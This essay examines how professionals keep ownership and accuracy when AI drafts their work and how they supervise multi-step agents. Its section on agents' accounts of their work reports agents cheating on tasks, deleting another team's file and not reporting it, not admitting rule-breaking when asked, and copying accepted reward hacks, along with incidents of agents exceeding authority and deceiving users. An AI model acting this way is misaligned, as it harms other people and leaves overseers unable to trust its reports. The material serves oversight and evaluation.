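Professionals often say that they stay in control because they finish the work before it goes out. In a 2024 study by Kobiella and colleagues, some young professionals using ChatGPT felt in control because they added the "final touches". They did have the power to change the text, but newer experiments suggest that people use this power less fully than they think.

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people writing texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some texts alone. For the others, they supplied the details, an AI drafted about 150 words, and they edited the draft for at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves. A separate model then compared the texts' style.

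Editing moved the text towards the person's own style by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the AI's by 0.41. But the edited text was still much closer to AI writing than to what the same person wrote alone, a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. Yet participants rated their edited drafts just as true to their style as the texts they had written themselves, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future.

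Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the editors, because each person wrote the unassisted texts for different tasks from the edited ones. The model may also have picked up stylistic features that people don't care about. A bride who is happy with her vows has no reason to worry about the score, but a professional has more reason to, because the experiment shows that people can feel a text is fully theirs while most of the machine's choices remain in it.

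More editing may not solve this. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, people in the essay experiment changed an AI draft more than others changed their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Queiroz Da Silva, 2026) reports that both people and language models often worked on the weakest sections of scientific abstracts and failed to improve the stronger ones. The 2014 sentence is well written, so an editor looking for weak prose would probably leave it alone.

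People correct factual errors when they know the facts. In the style experiment, participants reported fixing factual content in about 31% of the drafts, even though the AI had worked from details they had supplied minutes earlier. They could do this because they had invented those details. One of the science journalists expected it to be much harder with somebody else's research, saying that editing a pitch to be faithful to a study was "way harder than reading the study and then writing your own".

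The person who signs the work still needs to make the last edit, because it is the final chance to remove an error. But this edit protects accuracy only if they check the text against its sources, and it is a poor measure of how much of the text they shaped.

### Interfaces that leave more to the writer

The design of a tool affects how much of the writing people keep for themselves, sometimes without their choosing. The clearest evidence is about the length of suggestions. Nishal and colleagues cite an experiment in which writers who received paragraph-length suggestions felt less ownership and satisfaction than those who received single sentences, even though they edited the paragraphs and their writing improved. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* also said that short suggestions helped them feel in control because they had to do more of the writing.

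Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor with several protective features. It made suggestions only when the writer asked, offered at most one sentence at a time, and showed each suggestion in grey until the writer accepted or ignored it. In their study, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with these suggestions, and a cover letter with the same kind of suggestions from a writing coach called Emma.

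Ownership still fell, by 1.03 points out of 7 for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. Around 30% of the words in the finished texts came from the AI, and people made fewer edits than in the email. Everyone wrote the email without AI and the other two texts with it, so some of the drop could come from how people feel about proposals and cover letters. The experiment also can't show what effect the grey text or the request button had, because everybody had both.

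The study did test one feature by random assignment. Half the participants gave a sample of their writing, and the tool imitated its style. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than that of the others, even though the share of AI text in their work was also about five percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues present this imitation as a way to preserve authorship. It could be a risk for someone who has to answer for the text, such as a surveyor, because a false statement in their own style may be harder to recognise as something they didn't write.

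Marking the AI's text could help with that, but in this editor the grey text turned black as soon as the writer accepted a suggestion. A surveyor reading the finished report would need the marks to stay. *DraftMarks* (2025) describes a tool that leaves traces of AI involvement that readers can see in the final document. A firm could use these traces to find the passages that no person drafted, although a passage the surveyor wrote from memory may need checking just as much.

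There is less evidence about tone. Giving the suggestions a friendly coach's name did not prevent the loss of ownership, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare tentative suggestions with assured ones. They noticed, though, that suggestions without a personal style sometimes sounded more confident than the writer's own text. A tool that wrote "possibly re-covered, no record attached" would give the surveyor more reason to check than one that wrote "re-covered in 2014", as long as it didn't hedge everything else too.

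Tools can also ask the person for material instead of supplying it. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared the two approaches for people writing about gratitude. Participants found writing easier when the AI contributed text, but saw the result as more their own when it only gave them a structure. Among those whose AI contributed text, people who took more of its suggestions reported less ownership and control. In *Between the Spark and the System*, an online experiment with 400 people doing a creative task, participants also felt more ownership when AI assisted them than when it automated the work.

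Creative writers are the people who most want to keep the wording for themselves, but researchers have often built them tools that write alongside the author. Reza and colleagues sorted the writing systems described in 109 papers and found that half of those for creative writing worked this way. They consider this design the most likely to threaten ownership.

### What each kind of control protects

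The evidence on ownership comes largely from experiments. These measured how good a text was but not whether it was true, so this table's judgements about accuracy rest mostly on reasoning.

| Control point | Sense of ownership | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Some protection, at least for stories | Good protection, if it keeps unsupported claims out |
| Research | Little effect for most people, if they still choose what to use | Strong protection, if the signer opens the sources |
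| Main idea | Strong protection for people who write to convey content | Strong protection where the signer's judgement is the main check |
| Outline | Some protection, though a draft can add ideas | Some protection, because additions stand out against it |
| Wording | The strongest protection in experiments | Uncertain; writing may expose gaps in understanding |
| Choice among versions | Keeps a feeling of control | Little protection if the versions share an error |
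| Last edit | A strong feeling, even when much AI text remains | Strong protection only with verification |

People best protect both ownership and accuracy by keeping control of the brief and the main idea. Doing the wording themselves mainly protects ownership, but it usually takes longer and leaves the text somewhat less polished. Choosing the sources themselves mainly protects accuracy, and most people are content to let the AI do the initial search.

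A sense of ownership should matter to a firm only if it changes what people do, and there is a little evidence that it can. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues (2026) in which people either wrote their own personal goals or received better ones that an AI had written from the same reflections. Two weeks later, 46.6% of the people with AI-written goals had acted on two or more of them, compared with 72.8% of those who had written their own. The sense of ownership explained about a third of the difference. However, acting on a personal goal is very different from looking up a roof approval, and nobody has shown that surveyors who feel more ownership check more.

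When time is short, the surveyor should therefore protect accuracy first by settling the diagnosis before the tool suggests one, choosing the records the report relies on, and telling the tool to add nothing to them. Any time left should go to writing by hand the passage the buyer is most likely to phone about, because the surveyor will have to explain it without the tool.

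## Supervising AI agents that work through many steps

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Suppose the surveyor's firm replaces its drafting tool with an agent. The surveyor uploads the notes and photographs in the evening and goes home. Overnight, the agent searches the council's records, looks up repair costs, emails the seller's solicitor with a question and writes the report. In the morning, the surveyor finds a fourteen-page report and a log of three hundred steps. The report cites a real roof approval from 2014, but the approval is for the house next door.

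The surveyor could have set the plan, approved each action, interrupted the agent partway through, or waited to inspect the result. Few people have time to do all of this for every job, and reading the whole log might take longer than writing the report. The agent's actions need supervision as well as its text. If the agent deleted some photographs to save space, the report wouldn't show it, and editing the report wouldn't bring them back.

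Most of the evidence is about programmers, because agents were still rare in other work in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. One user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges them into the shared code.

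### Experienced programmers in 2025

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 programmers at work and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

The programmers in the study kept close control over their agents. Of the eleven who were building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish a plan they had written. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the programmers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical participant asked for about two steps per prompt.

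Nine of the 13 programmers were working in a field they knew, and they read every change the agent made. Three others, working in an unfamiliar field, let the agent write the code and judged it mostly by running the program, although they watched its decisions closely and two of them stopped it from installing extra software. The last programmer wrote his own code. Reading unfamiliar code is slow, so it is understandable that programmers read less of it, but they then catch only the faults they can see when the program runs.

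The survey asked which tasks suited agents. The table counts the responses that mentioned each kind of task.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Business logic, or tasks that need specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
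| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

Business logic means the rules particular to an organisation, such as when a customer qualifies for a refund. An agent can't work these out from general knowledge of programming, and a program with the wrong refund rule will still run. None of the eight people who mentioned high-stakes work thought agents suited it, but the views of the other 91 are unknown.

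These programmers may be more careful than most, because they either knew that researchers were watching or chose to answer a survey that most recipients ignored. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether closer control led to better code. One participant used agents to finish a migration in three days. He thought it would have taken him two weeks without them, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug in it since.

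### Approvals in 2026

One survey respondent had already noticed that new models could handle larger tasks than those of a few months before. Since then, handing over two steps at a time has come to fit less well with how people use agents. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary of the piece, the time Claude Code worked before stopping in the longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

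New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that users change method as they gain experience, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

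This is a sensible explanation, but a higher rate of interruption doesn't prove better supervision. People who no longer approve each action can stop one only by interrupting, and experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. The study doesn't establish whether they interrupted at the right moments.

The evidence is clearer that asking people to approve every action works badly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive person would approve those too. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and the developer site Hyrax reports that they caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

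A classifier, an automatic filter that checks whether an action is dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In August 2026, Anthropic made this filter, rather than prompting the user, the default for most individual and team plans. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it says business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival coding tool, also say people stop reading after enough requests, but they too were launching an automatic reviewer. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss as marketing. Human approval of every step would have stopped only about 16 of the 116 commands the filter missed, if people caught the same share of those as they did of the whole set.

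The filter is meant to catch dangerous actions, but a safe action can still be a mistake. If an agent opens the council's record for the house next door by mistake, it harms nobody, so such a filter would probably allow it.

People seem to pay much more attention to plans than to individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its requests. Some of that difference must arise because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to list the files in a folder. But the difference also suggests that programmers still control the design, as they did in 2025, even as they give up approving each step. These figures describe Anthropic's customers and may not hold for engineers inside the leading AI companies.

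### Reviewing the code that agents write

If people approve fewer steps, more depends on the review at the end. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory of what programmers think is happening to it.

In most of these accounts, the first problem is the volume of code, because a team can review more only by adding reviewers or taking time from other work. One writer predicted that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a sprint (usually a week or two) would skim them. Another felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after writing code for twice as long. Agarwal and colleagues propose that fatigue makes reviews shallower, and that programmers then understand less of the code they have to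 review next.

Reviewers also often have to work out what a change is for, because there is no human author to ask. Even a careful reviewer may then approve well-written code that does the wrong thing.

Several writers connected this with responsibility. One argued that nobody owns code that no human has reviewed deeply. Another claimed that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors then know they must answer for their code. These claims are plausible, but they are opinions from the internet, and some come from companies that sell review tools or may be machine-written. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as something to test.

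Agarwal and colleagues' own data on public projects are more encouraging than the opinions. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for code written by people. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if more pull requests are reviewed but each review is less thorough.

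Who reviews the code also matters. In the same data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. That developer could count as an independent reviewer because they did not write the code, but they chose the task and wanted it finished, which puts them closer to an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' code seemed to get more or less independent review than human code depended on whether they counted this developer as an independent reviewer.

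### When somebody else chose the system

*From Tool to Agent*, based on interviews with 16 people in healthcare, finance and management, describes workers who had much less say than a programmer, who can at least stop an agent after starting it. Most of the workers' systems were simpler than a coding agent, but their employers had given those systems real decisions to make.

The doctors still made the final call, and their AI systems only offered suggestions. At the banks, a system approved or refused loans and the staff had to tell the customer. One banker said that customers asked her, not the system, why they had been refused. A loan officer could not explain to two friends in very similar situations why one was approved and the other refused. Two branch managers had seen the system refuse loans without considering that a medical event or a natural disaster had caused the customer's bankruptcy,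 and they had little means of adding that information.

*From Tool to Agent* calls this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for decisions a system has made. The workers in management jobs could formally disagree with the system, but doing so was burdensome. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and anyone who chose differently had to explain why. Similarly, a surveyor whose firm expected staff to accept the agent's report could correct the roof's history, but each correction would look like a delay that needed a reason.

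The study recommends that before organisations introduce such a system, they decide where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output, and what that person will need as a result. The bankers' needs would include the reasons for a refusal, what the customer could change, and a way to correct the system when it lacked relevant facts. The study is based on sixteen interviews, so it can't estimate how common the problem is, but employers could ask these questions with little effort.

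### An agent's account of its own work

When an agent finishes, it usually provides a short summary, such as "all tests pass" or "roof history confirmed". Busy people are tempted to review this summary instead of the work, even though it is another machine draft and the agent may have reached its result in a way they would never have allowed.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*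 that the highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Anyone who checked only the free space would have found the task complete.

The exact scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models mean little. The scenarios also give agents opportunities to cheat that everyday work may not. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough that the same amount of supervision could be adequate for one model and far too little for another. A firm should also check the score of the exact version it uses. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default, it recommended Claude Opus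 5 for tasks lasting hours, and that model cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined models on hacking exercises with set rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules. When the researchers asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, which is plausible in an exercise that asks for hacking, but they would still mislead a person who relied on them.

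The log of what the agent did is better evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an independent evaluator of AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to end up in such a collection.

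Automatic tests of the finished work help, but an agent can try to pass the tests without doing the task. In experiments with six leading models, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) told agents that he would accept any work that passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. The share rose to 94% among agents that had seen another agent's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A team that runs several agents together should therefore remove a rejected cheat from the agents' shared record as well as refuse to merge it.

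### Choosing where to step in

Checking the plan before approving it is the best use of a few minutes of attention. Plans are short, people evidently reject bad ones, and correcting one can save hours of work in the wrong direction. But approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. Eight of the 13 programmers whom Huang and colleagues observed said that agents might do more than they asked, such as rewriting whole sections of code or creating extra files.

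Approving steps is the only one of the three that can stop a harmful action just before it happens. It fails when requests come so often that people stop reading them, so it makes sense to save it for actions that are hard to undo and let a filter handle the rest. Some programmers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar rule for code review, with human approval for important changes and automatic checks for routine ones.

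Inspecting the result is the most necessary check, because the signer is responsible for the finished work rather than the plan. It is also the slowest, and it comes too late to stop the agent from sending or deleting something. Reviewers should start with the work and its sources, consult the log to settle doubts, and use the agent's summary only to find things.

The surveyor might spend five minutes in the evening on a plan that includes the full address and an instruction to leave the roof's history blank if the agent finds no record. The firm could require approval only before the agent sends an email or deletes a file, which might reduce the requests from three hundred a night to two. In the morning, the surveyor would still have to open the council's record, and would see from the address at the top that it is for the property next door.

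## Deciding how thorough the check should be

The surveyor should open the council's record, which takes only a few minutes. But a fourteen-page report contains dozens of other claims, and few clients would pay for someone to verify them all. Translators met this problem earlier than most professionals because they were correcting machine drafts long before AI tools could write survey reports. They agree with the client beforehand on how good the text has to be. That standard doesn't determine how many minutes a check should take, but calculating the cost of errors can help.

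### Light and full post-editing

ISO's *Translation services* (2017), the international standard for editing machine translations, defines two levels of post-editing. Light post-editing aims only for a text that people can understand, while full post-editing aims for one comparable to a human translation. The choice depends on what the text is for. Light post-editing may be enough for a supplier's email when a manager just wants the gist, but not for the instructions on a medicine.

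The standard's requirements apply only to full post-editing, while an annex gives guidance on light post-editing. So a translation company's certificate under the standard is no evidence of how it handles light post-editing.

Buyers may also confuse the terms for these checks. ISO uses "revision" for comparing a translation with the original text, and "verification" for a project manager's confirmation that the job meets its specifications. A surveyor who ordered a translation of a foreign building certificate and heard that it had passed verification might wrongly assume this meant that someone had compared it with the original.

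ISO is revising the standard to cover language models as well as older translation systems. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *Translation services* (2026), was open for public comment until November 11, 2026. Its contents list includes a clause on levels of post-editing and annexes on generative AI and on deciding whether a text is suitable for post-editing. In the British notice of the draft, BSI's *Translation services. Post-editing of non-human translation output. Requirements*, the scope no longer includes the word "full", but light post-editing is still covered only in an annex of guidance. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for a British translation trade body, explains that the revisers want the client's specifications to guide the level of editing and want more attention to risk.

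The American standards organisation ASTM has a similar arrangement. Under its *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), clients should work out what kind of translation they need and select a grade before the job starts. ASTM has also developed translation labels for the eventual reader. Its *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2024) proposed replacing two labels from the 2023 edition, "Bilingually Reviewed Translation" and "Unedited Machine Translation", with "Professionally Verified Translation" and "Un-Verified Translation".

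*Labels for Translation Output* (Melby, 2024) explains that the older labels did not show whether the reviewer was qualified. Under the proposed labels, "verified" means that a qualified professional translator has checked that the translation corresponds to the original. A translation by an unqualified person therefore counts as unverified even if no machine was involved. Most people who need a translation can't read the original, so they can't tell a fluent translation with a serious error from a correct one.

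These labels are more useful than a "drafted with AI" note on a survey report because they describe the check as well as the drafting. Other professions could use similar labels, but translators can tell more easily when a full check is complete, because each sentence of a translation has a counterpart in one source text. The surveyor's sources are spread over a notebook, sixty photographs and the council's records, and some of the report's claims may have no source at all. A "verified" label on a survey report would therefore mean little without a list of the claims that someone had checked.

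### How long to keep looking

The time a tool saves is a poor guide to whether the check was long enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts given the same machine draft of a one-page financial brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves twenty-eight more minutes but leaves the wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

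Lijo's model of checking weighs those two costs against each other. It uses four quantities:

- q is the probability that a draft contains an error.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error found during the check.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them. An escaped error is one that is still in the work when it is released.

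The reviewer searches steadily without knowing where the error is. A check of t minutes misses a share of the errors equal to e^(−t/k), where e is about 2.718. If k is 5 minutes, a five-minute check misses 37% of the errors, a ten-minute check 14% and a twenty-minute check 2%.

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q ÷ k. Each error found saves c − R minutes, because somebody pays for a repair instead of an escape. The first minute is worth more than it costs only if q × (c − R) ÷ k is greater than 1. Checking therefore pays only if

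q > k ÷ (c − R)

Each further minute is worth less than the one before, because an error that was there would probably have turned up already. After t minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an error nobody has found is q × e^(−t/k). The reviewer should stop when the next minute is worth exactly what it costs:

q × e^(−t/k) × (c − R) ÷ k = 1

Solving this for t gives the best length for the check, where ln is the natural logarithm:

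t = k × ln(q × (c − R) ÷ k)

The same equation gives the share of drafts that go out with an error. When checking stops, the remaining risk is k ÷ (c − R), which is the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile.

In Lijo's main example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. The table adds a less harmful error and a more harmful one, and assumes that 5% of drafts are wrong. The averages include checking, repairs and uncaught errors.

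| Cost of an escaped error | Checking pays if the error rate is above | Best check | Drafts released with an error | Average cost with no check | Average cost with the best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | None | 5% | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 600 minutes (10 hours) | 0.85% | 9 minutes | 0.85% | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes (100 hours) | 0.08% | 20 minutes | 0.08% | 300 minutes | 26 minutes |

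The surveyor's email about access to the house belongs in the first row, and the roof's history probably belongs in the last. The surveyor earlier sorted these tasks by their stakes to decide which to hand over, and the same sorting now determines how long to check each one. Checking time should grow more slowly than the stakes, because the first few minutes find most errors. An error that costs ten times as much justifies only about twelve more minutes of checking.

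The surveyor has only ten minutes to read the whole report. In the last row, stopping after ten minutes instead of twenty would raise the share of reports released with an error from 0.08% to 0.68%. The average total time per report, including time lost to errors and their consequences, would rise from 26 minutes to 51, because those losses would grow by about 35 minutes while reading time fell by only ten.

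These results hold only for a check that can find the error. Proofreading can't find a wrong date that is used consistently throughout a draft, so its k is effectively infinite and no amount of it is worth the time. The five minutes in the example have to be spent on verification.

### Better drafts and easier checks

A more accurate drafting tool at first saves review time without improving quality. In the middle row of the table, halving the tool's error rate from 5% to 2.5% shortens the best check from about nine minutes to five and a half. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%, because the reviewer has less reason to keep looking and stops sooner. Quality improves only when the tool's own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer no longer checks drafts.

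Making errors easier to find usually shortens the best check and reduces the share of drafts released with an error. If the tool links each claim to a document and this halves k to 2.5 minutes, then at a 5% error rate the best check falls to about six minutes and the share of drafts released with an error falls to 0.42%. The best check can get longer if the tool is already nearly good enough to trust. At a 1% error rate, halving k lengthens it from under a minute to about two minutes, because a search that was barely worthwhile now finds errors faster, but the total cost still falls.

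Checking also limits how much time a better tool can save. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, in September 2025, it said leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure covers only the model's time. According to Lijo, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If reviewers accepted every draft, the work would be 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If they accepted only the 39% that graders had rated better than the expert's work, and redid the rest from scratch, it would be 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but even a perfect model that wrote instantly could not exceed 3.7 times unless the review became faster.

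### The cost of trusting a tool too much

A reviewer needs an estimate of q, and a wrong estimate can waste a lot of time. Suppose each escaped error loses 6,000 minutes and 5% of drafts are wrong, but the surveyor believes that only 0.5% are. The formula then gives a check of nine minutes instead of twenty. The surveyor saves about 11.5 minutes on each report, but ten times as many errors escape, which loses an extra 45 minutes per report on average. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per report, though the surveyor's timesheet would record only the time saved on checking.

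If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, the same mistake leads the surveyor to skip the check, for a net loss of about 16 minutes. A surveyor who believes the tool is ten times worse than it is loses only about seven minutes a report, at either level of stakes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore better to guess high.

A firm has to check drafts and count the mistakes to find its error rate. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, so that it can stop checking work in the middle row. Lijo calculates that it would need 352 drafts in a row with no errors, a run that would happen only 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.85%. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so the firm would need about 11 clean drafts for the 30-minute error and about 3,600 for the 6,000-minute one.

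Few offices could meet this test. A tool that was wrong in 0.5% of drafts would be good enough to use unchecked in the middle row, but it would have only about a 17% chance of producing 352 drafts without an error. A firm that wrote ten reports a week would need eight months to check that many, and the supplier might well replace the underlying model before then. The count also applies to only one kind of work, so a clean record on window descriptions would not justify trusting the tool on roof approvals.

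Some professionals must keep checking even when the formula favours stopping. A Florida lawyer who must state in a filing that its authorities exist can't rely on a low average error rate, because the statement is about those particular authorities. Such a lawyer can use the formula only as a guide to how much checking to do beyond what the rule requires.

### Where the model is too simple

Lijo is an independent researcher who wrote the paper alone, with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The mathematics is older and well established, and comes from Koopman's work for the US Navy in the 1940s and his later paper on how to distribute a search. But it is uncertain whether checking a document resembles such a search.

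In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer never mistakes a correct statement for an error. Real reports can contain several errors, and a hurried correction can introduce another. The exact figures also depend on how quickly the chance of finding an error falls off. When Lijo tried two other patterns of search, the formula for the best checking time no longer held. Still, excessive trust never led to slower or more accurate work in any of the 12 comparisons.

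Reviewers may also stop at the first error they find instead of checking for a set time. The share of drafts released with an error then falls slightly as the tool gets worse, because the reviewer plans a longer search. In the middle row, the share is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are.

The surveyor also knows more than a searcher who has no idea where to look. Dates, and claims that appear in none of the surveyor's notes, are obvious places to start. For a single claim with a known source, there is no search at all, only the time it takes to look it up. The rule is then simpler:

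look it up if the chance that it is wrong × (c − R) is greater than the minutes the lookup takes

Suppose the council's record takes four minutes to open and a wrong roof date would waste 6,000 minutes. Looking it up is worthwhile if the date has more than about a 0.07% chance of being wrong. With only ten minutes, the surveyor should therefore choose claims one at a time, starting with those where a mistake is likely, serious and quick to detect, instead of reading from page 1 until the time runs out.

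Firms will often find c, the cost of an error in minutes, the hardest value to estimate. Few keep records of what past errors cost, and harm such as a buyer's ruined finances can't really be measured in minutes. Lijo suggests calculating the value of c above which the tool would no longer be worth using. One example uses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the extra 24.5 percentage points of wrong answers gives about 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 on that task was worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time than that. A manager may not know whether c is 600 minutes or 6,000, but will usually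 know whether it is more than 47.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI systems that check other AI systems' drafts, an arrangement some firms already use. The test included no people, so it can't show how a surveyor would behave.

Each draft was a brief that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from company filings published after the AI models' training data were collected, so the reviewer could not remember them. A draft was either correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted, such as a number from another company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking everything would take 27 minutes, which saves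 time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

In one experiment, Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts, but hardly ever did a partial check. In 96% of the 120 reviews, it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and at 10% and above it checked everything in every review.

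Partial checks were still useful. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single lookup exposed the error about twice as often as a random one would have (32% against 15%), so the reviewer evidently had some idea of where to look. The reviewer seems to have followed the arithmetic in its instructions, which encouraged it to check either everything or nothing. A firm that gives an AI reviewer such instructions should consider requiring a few lookups even when the expected error rate is low.

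Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the drafts but told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it checked every time and no errors escaped. Based on the minutes its instructions assigned to checks and errors, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

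A warning did not fix this. In a third set of 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Yet whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, in any of these sets, it corrected the error. The errors got through because the reviewer didn't look, so a firm would do better to leave a supplier's accuracy claims out of the instructions than to include them with a caution.

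Apart from the planted errors, the drafting tool, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. When Sonnet reviewed 20 of these drafts, it checked every line and corrected nothing. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long. With 140 clean drafts, the error rate is probably below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worth its cost. At those prices, the review was a waste, but nobody could have known this without checking many drafts.

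The evidence is still narrow. Lijo tested one reviewer on one kind of brief. The errors were planted, and the reviewer's instructions stated the prices. Nine lookups caught every error, so the experiment could not test the prediction that errors escape review at a constant rate as the drafting tool improves. Nobody has yet tested that prediction on people either.

### When the worker and the employer want different checks

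Lijo's formula includes all the time lost to an escaped error, whoever loses it, but the checker may not. Suppose an error wastes 600 minutes in total, only 60 of them the surveyor's. By the same arithmetic, checking saves the surveyor time only if more than 10% of drafts are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, a nine-minute check would be best for the firm and its clients, but a surveyor who considered only their own time would not check at all.

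*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict and also lets the worker do the task by hand. In the model, workers weigh the chance of success against the effort. They differ in how efficiently they do the task themselves and how well they catch the AI's errors. The employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

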